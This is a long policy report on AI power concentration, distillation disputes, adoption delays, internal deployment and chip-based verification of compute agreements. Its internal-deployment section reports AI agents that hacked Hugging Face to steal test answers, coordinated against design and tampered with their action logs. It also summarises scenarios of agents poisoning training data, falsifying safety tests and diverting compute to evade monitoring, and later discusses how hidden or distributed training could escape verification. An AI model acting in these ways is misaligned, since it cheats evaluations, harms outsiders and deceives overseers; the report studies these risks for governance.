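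These figures probably make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for as easily, and its results suggest that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher on their combined benchmarks. The published lags also leave out any unreleased models the leaders are using internally.

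Many customers don't need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that by July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of AI systems. That ranking exaggerates their share of the whole market, because most people who use Claude, for example, don't get it through OpenRouter. Cheap alternatives could still limit concentration by reducing what the leading companies can charge, which would leave them less money for chips.

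### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement", CyberScoop reported. In February, Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

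China's foreign ministry called the September accusations unfounded and credited the country's own technological strength, ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). At talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. The commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

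The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of fraudulent accounts shows how hard companies tried to collect answers, but not how much the answers improved their models. Ho estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which suggests that it matters a great deal but would not by itself make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

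If followers depend mainly on distillation, American companies could leave them far behind by keeping their best models for internal research, or by getting better at detecting people who collect answers from their models to train others. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that better detection would make distilled models' abilities less likely to last. If followers rely more on their own engineering, restricting access to American models would slow them less.

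Distilling a leader's model can't by itself take a company past that model, but it can let the company catch up with less compute. That leaves more compute for its own research, which could make it easier to overtake the leader later. This possibility counts against US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim in September that China can "never get ahead" because its companies distil American models.

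### Fewer developers at the frontier, more holders of dangerous models

Development could concentrate at the frontier even while dangerous capabilities spread. Suppose a leading developer's model first reaches a dangerous capability in January, and an open-weight model matches it in July. Thousands of organisations could then have the capability. But if progress were ten times as fast as before, the leader would have made five years of progress at the old pace in those six months, and perhaps only one or two rivals would still be close.

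This seems the most likely result if automated research greatly speeds up progress. A large compute advantage helps a company stay ahead, but it does not stop others from reaching any given level of capability later. If the leaders released nothing, followers could no longer distil their newest models, but they could still make their own training more efficient.

How fast dangerous capabilities spread depends heavily on a few companies' decisions about releasing weights, which can change quickly. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of becoming more closed. Governments also influence these decisions. Commentators in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* read a July speech by China's president, Xi Jinping, as strong support for openness.

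Davidson and colleagues expect power to be most concentrated if better software alone drives the acceleration, because whoever has the chips and the best algorithms would then have control. They think this would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI compute is located, and that a single company could pull far ahead if the acceleration were large enough. Concentration at the frontier may be temporary, however.

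If software gains slow and further progress requires better chips, countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, gain influence. If progress requires much larger factories and more energy, China and the Gulf states may gain too, because they can expand their industry quickly. But these later stages could take years, and a company or government with a large lead might use it to keep others from catching up.

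### What each outcome would mean for governance

Two or three frontier developers would be easier to supervise than twenty, but officials could find it harder to make any of them change course.

Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no one can "vastly out-think and out-execute" everyone else. A state with a modest lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare, and rivals who expected this might threaten or attack that state first. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence important officials. In the longer run, automating the work of government could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. Davidson and colleagues mention that the leaders of the most advanced AI project could use it to stage a coup.

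A developer could become too powerful for its regulator to control without going that far. The EU can fine a company or have its model withdrawn from the market, but these penalties would matter less to a company that gained most from using its best model in its own research than to one that needed European customers. Officials might also need equally capable AI to check what the company told them, and the company might be the only supplier.

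The country where the developer operates would have more leverage. A company that is far ahead in software still depends on buildings, electricity and chips, and the government can cut off its electricity or send in the police. But if the company and its home government work together, that government faces few outside checks. Chan and colleagues also warn that poorly designed powers to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. They suggest that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, so the spread that makes dangerous models hard to control might also limit what the leading developer could do with its advantage.

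If many organisations have dangerous models, rules that apply to only a handful of developers, such as California's strictest requirements, cover too little of the risk. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the framework does not cover open-weight models. An order to withdraw a model would achieve little once thousands of people had copies of it.

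Regulators would have a better chance before the release, because only a few companies can train an open-weight model close to the frontier. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, so American and European officials would probably need China's cooperation to stop a release. Without it, they could still use the lag to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the same safeguards. If research were moving ten times as fast, defenders with a six-month lag would still have only six months to prepare for what used to be five years of new capabilities.

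## Whether faster research would quickly change real-world risk

If automated research produced five years' worth of new AI capabilities in six months, real-world harm might not grow as quickly. Somebody has to put a capability to use before it affects anyone outside the laboratory, and that often takes longer than the research did. If it always took longer, governments would have much more time than the pace of research suggests. They could also keep assuming that risk arises mainly after a model's release, even if their compute thresholds had stopped working.

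### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for expecting a long delay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By a normal technology they mean one like electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do it. They divide the process into four stages:

- Invention: researchers develop new AI methods, such as large language models.
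- Innovation: companies turn those methods into products and applications.
- Adoption: a person or organisation decides to use a product.
- Diffusion: that use spreads through the economy.

Automated AI research speeds up invention, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages, product development and adoption, determine when most benefits and harms arrive, "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Suppose a new medical use of AI takes two years of research, three years of product development and ten years to spread through hospitals. If research becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from 15 years to 13.2, and if research takes no time, it falls to 13.

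Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity, because factory owners gained little from simply installing electric power. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

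Software spreads faster than dynamos did. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison ignores how many hours people spend using AI, and that a PC cost far more than access to a chatbot. An AI product can be available to everyone on the day it launches, but people still need time to change how they work and to learn where it fails.

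The delay is longest where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because companies could not safely put vastly more unproven cars on the road each time. Even in less dangerous work, AI developers may have to learn each sector's work separately, because much of what an organisation knows is not written down and privacy rules can stop it from sharing the rest.

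Recent reports from companies fit this picture fairly well. Executives at firms that had adopted AI aggressively told the management professor Ethan Mollick that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year. Mollick (2026) reports in *The Organizational AI Gap* that this caused infighting and confusion about how to coordinate work, but no company-wide boom. These are anecdotes, and the executives may be exaggerating. But the reports suggest that changing an organisation is the slow part, since a small group that doesn't have to wait for the rest of a company can change very fast.

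### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. A very capable system has little power if nobody connects it to money, machines or important computer networks. On their account, people would lose control of AI in two steps. More capable systems would first gain more power, and people would then fail to control them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from gaining that power. Researchers who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can do this, so they concentrate on aligning powerful systems with human interests.

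Many of the methods they propose come from ordinary engineering. A company can give an AI system only the permissions its task requires, audit its work, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it at a preset limit. They also expect access to grow gradually, because a system must prove reliable at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws on the way, its owner would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory.

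Competition could tempt companies to skip these steps. The history of self-driving cars suggests that doing so doesn't always benefit them. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the market leader. Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media went differently, partly because it is much harder to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm than to a car.

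They leave military AI out of their analysis, although a sudden military lead is one of the dangers that worry people who expect an intelligence explosion. They also wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks. AI research itself now looks like an exception. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

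### Why resilience comes first

Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep improving, so they want governments to centre policy on resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. In the case of phishing, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work against a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

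The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), argues that such restrictions delay the spread of these capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only that far behind the best closed ones. It adds that if nonproliferation were the main defence, a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could cause instability.

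On this point they agree with people who expect automated research to undermine compute thresholds, but they conclude that governments should never have depended on scarce compute or a small number of developers.

But defences have to spread too. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples of under-defended places include schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which also tend to adopt new technology slowly. A hospital that needs years to fit AI into its work may also need years to improve its security. Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They think this is partly because resilience requires many agencies and companies to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.

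Faster research would leave more kinds of attack without a defence if defences remained slow to deploy. Suppose one new kind of attack appears each year and defenders need 18 months to deploy protection against it. On average, 1.5 kinds of attack would have no defence in place at any time. If new kinds appeared ten times as often and deployment still took 18 months, the average would be 15. The increase could be smaller, because one defence may stop several kinds of attack and AI could shorten the 18 months, but AI would help least with the parts of deployment that depend on budgets, installation and training. So the pace of research matters even if resilience is the right strategy.

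### How the position has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor gave automated research little attention in 2025. They thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to reach a sudden moment when AI began to improve itself, and that the speed of research was not directly relevant to its impact.

That November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. Those three expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and expect progress to accelerate around the time AI automates AI research. According to an AI-generated abstract of the essay, the two groups nevertheless agree that AI works mostly as a normal, tool-like technology until someone builds much more general systems. Both groups expect AI to score close to the maximum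 on existing benchmarks by 2028, but expect rare, serious errors to keep it unsuitable for work that demands high reliability until at least 2029.

Their shared policy recommendations matter more here. Both groups want to keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously, and support transparency rules, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI development. They also want to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without outside oversight. So a person can expect AI's effects to take decades and still think governments need to know how much of its research a developer has automated.

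In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of real-world effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They are starting a research organisation, STABL, that will study recursive self-improvement among other topics. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones, and their first tests suggest that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

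Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as only the start of the analysis. People often observe that AI may speed up drug discovery but not the clinical trials that follow, which take years. The researchers go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing, for instance, and how regulators could change their procedures so that patients benefit sooner.

Removing bottlenecks to get the benefits of AI faster is a sensible goal, but it makes predictions based on past delays less reliable. If governments do this, they will also lose some of the delays that would have given them time to notice problems. Cutting pointless paperwork may not reduce safety at all, but shortening a trial leaves less time for a rare side effect to show up.

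### Whether skill at AI research would carry over

So far the argument has been about what happens once a capability exists. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automated research would quickly produce most of the important capabilities at all. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed's argument has four parts:

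1. AI systems become good mainly at tasks they can practise.
2. For most tasks outside programming, developers have no suitable data to practise on.
3. Simulations can't fully replace that data.
4. Developers therefore have to deploy AI in the real economy to improve it, and deployment takes time.

Programming is unusual because its written record consists largely of the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps that succeeded. Reed's example is the board game Dominion. Claude can write well about Dominion strategy because people have published a lot about it, but it isn't very good at playing the game. Automated researchers might make models much better at learning from each example, but that wouldn't help with work for which there are no examples.

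Reed also points to how developers now add skills to AI models. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for these models, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects a single failure. If training on one task improved performance broadly, developers would have less need to fix failures one at a time.

Simulation has two problems. First, automated researchers who never see real results can't tell whether a better score reflects a better model. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular benchmark. Second, some information doesn't exist until people respond to something real. For example, nobody can simulate exactly what customers will buy, because the customers haven't decided yet.

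Reed admits that part of this is a guess. An automated researcher might find a method that lets models learn a new job as fast as a capable person does, in which case a short period of real use could be enough. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But the leading developers already have customers in many industries, and some of those customers may agree to share data. The argument is a better reason to expect uneven progress than to expect slow progress everywhere.

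Events in 2026 support the view that AI progress will be uneven across fields. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mollick notes that betting markets had not expected a proof until 2035. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, while running a company or negotiating a treaty gives much slower and less clear feedback.

Uneven progress is less reassuring when the tasks that are easiest to check are dangerous. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so a model can practise hacking much as it practises programming. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) cites a benchmark of 898 real software vulnerabilities that models had to turn into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120, and the slightly older GPT-5.4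 on 54. Biology is harder to practise because its experiments are slow. This suggests that automated research would increase the danger from hacking sooner than the danger from biological weapons.

### Attacks that need no adoption

In a 2026 essay, the journalist Derek Thompson called the normal-technology essay one of the wisest pieces he had read about AI. He accepted its view of the labour market, noting that employment and pay were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed easy to automate. But he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological risks.

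Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their argument about misuse had never relied on slow adoption. They wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal group has no compliance department, and it can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten if failures have few consequences. It resembles Mollick's three-person teams more than a bank. The risk of misuse depends on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

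In cybersecurity, they expect defenders to do reasonably well eventually. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders came to use them routinely, helped by their deeper access to the systems they were testing. Chan and colleagues also think that attack and defence in largely digital fields could both move at the speed of AI.

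The transition may still be painful. When computer worms first spread across the internet, defenders were overwhelmed for a while, and 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. Even when AI can write a repair within minutes of finding a flaw, somebody has to install it, and some hospitals and power companies run equipment that they can't easily switch off to update. Willison thinks the Hugging Face case shows that unequal access to the best models also makes software harder to secure.

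Defence is at a greater disadvantage in biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that viruses then copy themselves and spread on their own. A vaccine helps only after people have manufactured it, distributed it and given it to each recipient. Designing vaccines ten times faster would therefore leave much of the response as slow as before. A model that can help with a biological weapon could also appear before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

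A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. These take time to acquire, and better AI research doesn't directly supply any of them. This is probably the best reason to think that faster AI research would not bring an equally fast increase in biological attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate defences on these requirements, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would help against any attacker, with or without AI. But one successful attack could be catastrophic, so governments need these measures in place before it happens and can't wait for a rise in attacks as evidence that the risk has grown.

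### Harm from models that nobody has released

A developer can also cause harm with a model that no outsider can use. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, may come before a public release or replace it. Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026) describes possible uses ranging from small, self-contained projects to running large parts of the company.

According to Willison, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal the answers to their test, which OpenAI was running on an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. Chan and colleagues add that the agents were meant to work separately, but coordinated and tried to tamper with the record of their actions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from its test.

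The harm was limited, and OpenAI had removed the safeguards deliberately, so the case is weak evidence of how often ordinary internal use will go wrong. It does show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that an internal test is a kind of deployment, and that they expect risks to arise in deployment. But the delays they describe hardly apply to internal use, because a developer using its own model doesn't need to build a polished product, persuade a customer or wait for a licence, and it knows its own work better than any outside supplier could.

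Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe what could go wrong when such models do much of the research. A misaligned agent could plant harmful content in the data for the next model or falsify the results of safety tests. It could also divert computing power meant for experiments to its own purposes, such as finding ways around the monitoring. People might not notice, because they would be reading less and less of the work.

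The paper, which grew out of a workshop with 20 experts, recommends that developers have two safeguards ready by the time AI agents automate most internal research. Developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. Clymer and colleagues consider most research automated when a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

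Anthropic may already have passed this threshold. If AI makes the company's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimated for the second quarter of 2026, giving up AI would reduce their output by 60%, while laying off half of them should reduce it by no more than about 50%. But the definition is easier to meet than its name suggests, since METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

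Automated research would shift more of the total risk inside AI companies. As AI did more of the work, they would run more agents with greater access and less supervision. Their newest internal models would also be further ahead of public ones. Most of the safety practices that Clymer and colleagues discuss take more than two years to prepare, and at ten times the old pace, two years would bring 20 years' worth of progress.

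By contrast, Reed argues that if AI needs real-world use to become good at most things, models used only inside AI companies would remain weak outside programming and research, and governments' growing attention to internal deployment "may well be misplaced". The Hugging Face case is evidence against this conclusion, because hacking skill alone was enough to do damage. But Reed may be right that a model improving inside a data centre would be a poor general or chief executive.

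### Whether current law reaches internal use

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, and cites provisions on both sides. The Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, to deployers based in the EU, and to systems whose output is used in the EU. Each of these provisions could cover some internal uses. But the Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.

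A company that uses a model only to build its next model could claim these exemptions. Regulators could reply that commercial product development is not purely scientific research, or that a model doing a company's daily work is already in service. The code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, which suggests that its drafters considered such use potentially harmful. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, neither developers nor regulators can be sure which obligations apply.

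California's SB 53 mentions internal use but leaves much to the company's discretion, and it did not cover the Hugging Face hack. More broadly, Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for AI research or don't specify which indicators companies have to report. A company could describe its risk management accurately without revealing that agents had begun doing a quarter of its research with little supervision.

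Testing had a similar gap in April 2025, when Clymer and colleagues wrote. The American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models used inside companies. Clymer and colleagues recommended continuous evaluation of internal models and rapid disclosure of catastrophic risks to a developer's home government. Access to internal models would also help officials who hold the normal-technology view, because they could see whether the developer was giving AI power faster than that view predicts.

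### Which risks wait for adoption

The table sorts the main risks by what has to happen, apart from AI research, before they cause serious harm.

| Risk | What else has to happen | Likely effect of much faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses across the economy | Companies build products and reorganise work | Small at first |
| Accidents in medicine or transport | Organisations test the system and give it control | Small at first |
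| Inequality, mass surveillance and loss of trust | Many companies or governments use AI widely | Gradual, but hard to reverse |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers get access to a capable model | Fast, above all for poorly defended targets |
| Biological attacks | Attackers obtain materials, equipment and practical skill | Uncertain, with a slow response if an attack succeeds |
| Harm from internal models | The developer gives its agents enough access | Fast, and possibly before any release |

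Some risks can move between these groups. A government that orders its agencies to use AI could bring about mass surveillance much sooner than ordinary diffusion would. Military use is especially hard to classify because armed forces are large bureaucracies that buy equipment slowly but may hurry if they think a rival is ahead.

Even if adoption is slow, the eventual change can be large. If a hospital takes five years to approve an AI system while research runs at ten times its old pace, the systems on sale at the end will reflect 50 more years of progress at the old pace. The hospital can install the system it tested, which will be badly outdated, or a new one that it knows little about. Regulators who approve medical or transport systems would face the same choice, even though nothing in their field had seemed urgent during those five years.

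Officials would also need different warning signs for different risks. Figures on how many firms use AI, and for how many hours, should give some warning of job losses or accidents in safety-critical work, but would give none of an attack by a three-person group or of AI agents misbehaving on a developer's own servers.

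## Whether automated research could outrun verification built into chips

Outsiders can't see what AI agents are doing on a developer's own servers, but the servers are large, expensive and full of chips that very few factories can make. Hardware-enabled verification takes advantage of this by using features of chips, servers and data centres to check compliance with an AI agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit the compute used to train any one model, each government would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would want to prove its own compliance by handing over its companies' models.

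Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem down into separate checks. A country or company first declares its large AI clusters and what it has used them for. The other side then has to confirm that:

- the declared work took place as described;
- that work followed the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large jobs;
- there are no undeclared clusters.

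Someone who wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest check.

### Counting and locating chips

A chip register would work much like a register of cars. Officials would give each advanced chip a unique identity at the factory and record its owner and location until it was destroyed. Inspectors would visit a random sample of sites and compare the chips there with the records. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, the class that includes AI chips, so a register could include nearly every new chip. Chips already in use are harder to register because officials would have to trace them to their current owners.

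Between inspections, officials could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the chip's location down to a region. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. If a chip stops answering, officials would not know why and should send an inspector.

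### Limiting and logging connections

Thousands of chips that train a model together have to combine their results repeatedly, which requires very fast connections. Answering users' questions requires far less traffic, since questions and answers are only text. Limiting connection speed could therefore slow training greatly with little effect on ordinary use. For example, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte of data. Sending it takes one second at a terabyte a second and about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second.

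The parties could also record what passes through the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices called network taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the data. An auditor can later pick some of the fingerprints and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it against the rules. The auditor sees the result but not the data. The operator can't substitute false data because it wouldn't match the fingerprints.

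Taps between individual chips inside the cluster would show much more of the work. But Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers often package the connecting hardware with the chips, so somebody would have to redesign that hardware.

### Attesting what a chip has run

Attestation means that a chip produces signed evidence of its own work. It starts with secure boot, which lets the chip run only approved system software. That software can record which code and data went into a job and which model came out, then sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. A related feature, confidential computing, lets one party test another's model without seeing it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools.

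Signed records could support many kinds of rules. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) mentions the properties of a training run, the use of specified safety tests and how people use the finished model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds how operators have connected the chips in a cluster.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, move the checking to a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. All instructions and data pass through this processor, so it can count operations and, in some versions, stop a job that has no licence. It erases its secret keys if somebody opens the enclosure. According to Ansari, the engineers who proposed FlexHEGs are confident that some version would work but expect early ones to compromise on security. They doubt that governments would accept chips that enforce a treaty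 fully automatically, partly because this would seem to violate their sovereignty.

Security researchers have often defeated protections of this kind, so a government determined to break the rules might be able to do the same on its own chips. Ansari therefore recommends the standard nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering should leave detectable evidence.

Auditors can also work without the chips' own records. The operator saves copies of a model at intervals during training, and the auditor reruns randomly chosen stretches on a separate, trusted cluster to check that the results match. The auditor then uses power meters to estimate roughly how much computing the whole data centre did. If the declared jobs account for only 7,000 of 10,000 busy chips, the operator has to explain the other 3,000.

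### Inspectors and insiders

Physical inspection is the oldest method. The International Atomic Energy Agency already looks for hidden nuclear work using visits, cameras and checks of a building's design during construction, and inspectors could use the same methods for data centres.

Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. These work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Any such contributor could reveal a secret training run, as could the people who build and maintain the data centre. Governments could set up these layers quickly because none of them needs new hardware.

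### What exists in late 2026

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. The table gives the ratings for the main ones.

| Layer | Rating in April 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Usable now | An agreement that lets inspectors in |
| Registering chips | Near-term | A shared register and records of older chips |
| Locating chips by timing | Near-term | Trusted servers and software on the chips |
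| Limiting connections | Near-term for wiring, speculative inside chips | Chips designed with such limits |
| Attesting what a chip has run | Needs research | Versions that cover a whole cluster and deter a hostile state |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | A working prototype |

Some commercial chips already have parts of the last two. Nvidia's H100, for example, has secure boot and counters that track its operations. But Nvidia meant the counters for finding faults, not for providing proof to a distrustful foreign government.

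Some of the legal groundwork also exists. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), the US government introduced conditions in January as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must vet their customers, certify that those customers keep the chips physically secure, and have an outside laboratory check the chips' performance.

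Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip verification, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they had started in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari thinks chipmaking may stay concentrated enough to impose such features until sometime between 2032 and 2036, which leaves little or no room for delay. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s early would cost $120 billion.

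This is why recent work concentrates on devices that fit onto existing chips. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum version, in which devices in the data centre would record its work and a small, tightly isolated cluster would check the records. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a similar design so that readers can look for faults on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Precise monitoring might take one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but would leave larger errors.

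On-chip verification could arrive soon enough if AI research keeps its old pace. If research moved ten times as fast, AI would make as much progress as in 55 to 80 years at the old pace before on-chip verification was ready. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers verification workable for many agreements and argues that research now would reduce the costs and security concerns that could later block an agreement.

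### A cluster that keeps shrinking

Even a finished scheme has a minimum size below which it can't reliably detect anything. The number of chips that a training run needs is

chips = total operations / (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

A forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would need about 32,000 chips if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use, $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $1 billion. If each chip and its cooling took 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster would draw about 45 megawatts. A project of that size needs its own building and a large grid connection, and both are hard to hide.

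If better algorithms made training a hundred times as efficient, the same capability would take 10^24 FLOP, which about 320 chips could perform in 90 days. The chips would cost less than $10 million, draw about 450 kilowatts and fit into 40 servers of eight chips each, which an operator could put in a corner of an ordinary data centre.

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They suggest governments might set the limit at hundreds of thousands of chips. The revoked Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 chips if each has a peak speed of 10^15. The table shows how large an efficiency gain would take the run below different minimum sizes, and how soon that would happen at the tenfold yearly gain that Ho thinks most likely.

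| Smallest cluster the scheme detects | Efficiency gain that hides the run | At tenfold a year | If research were ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | None needed | Already hidden | Already hidden |
| 10,000 chips | 3-fold | 6 months | 19 days |
| 1,000 chips | 32-fold | 18 months | 8 weeks |
| One eight-chip server | 4,000-fold | 3.6 years | 4 months |

Someone could also hide the forbidden run inside a declared data centre. If auditors could measure the computing done at a 100,000-chip site to within 1%, the margin of error would be 1,000 chips, three times what the run now needs. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and expect devices outside the chips to work best early in an agreement, while dangerous capabilities still take a lot of compute.

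These figures could overstate what small clusters can do. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements helped most at large scale, so a hundredfold gain for the leaders might be much smaller for somebody with 320 chips. On the other hand, a hidden project could run longer than 90 days, and faster chips would further reduce the number it needs.

### Work that looks ordinary or spreads out

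Many proposals depend on telling training apart from ordinary use. In one study that Ansari cites, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The study covered ten model designs, and the operators had no reason to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when operators do have a reason. Automated researchers might also invent training methods that produce unfamiliar patterns, even if nobody means to deceive an inspector.

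Some training already resembles ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into running the model while it attempts problems, as it would for a customer. Automated research is even closer to ordinary use, because the AI researchers are copies of a finished model that read, write code and discuss results. An agreement that restricted large training runs but allowed unlimited use of existing models would therefore not limit these AI researchers. Baker and colleagues include large-scale use in their scheme, so auditors could in principle check what the copies were doing. But Ansari finds almost no work on governing the computing used to run models.

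Developers can also divide training among several sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and in one case the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Astral Codex Ten replies that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of the scale of frontier models. If a frontier run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 0.1% of it is 5 × 10^23, which is far too little for the forbidden run today but half of what it would need after the hundredfold gain.

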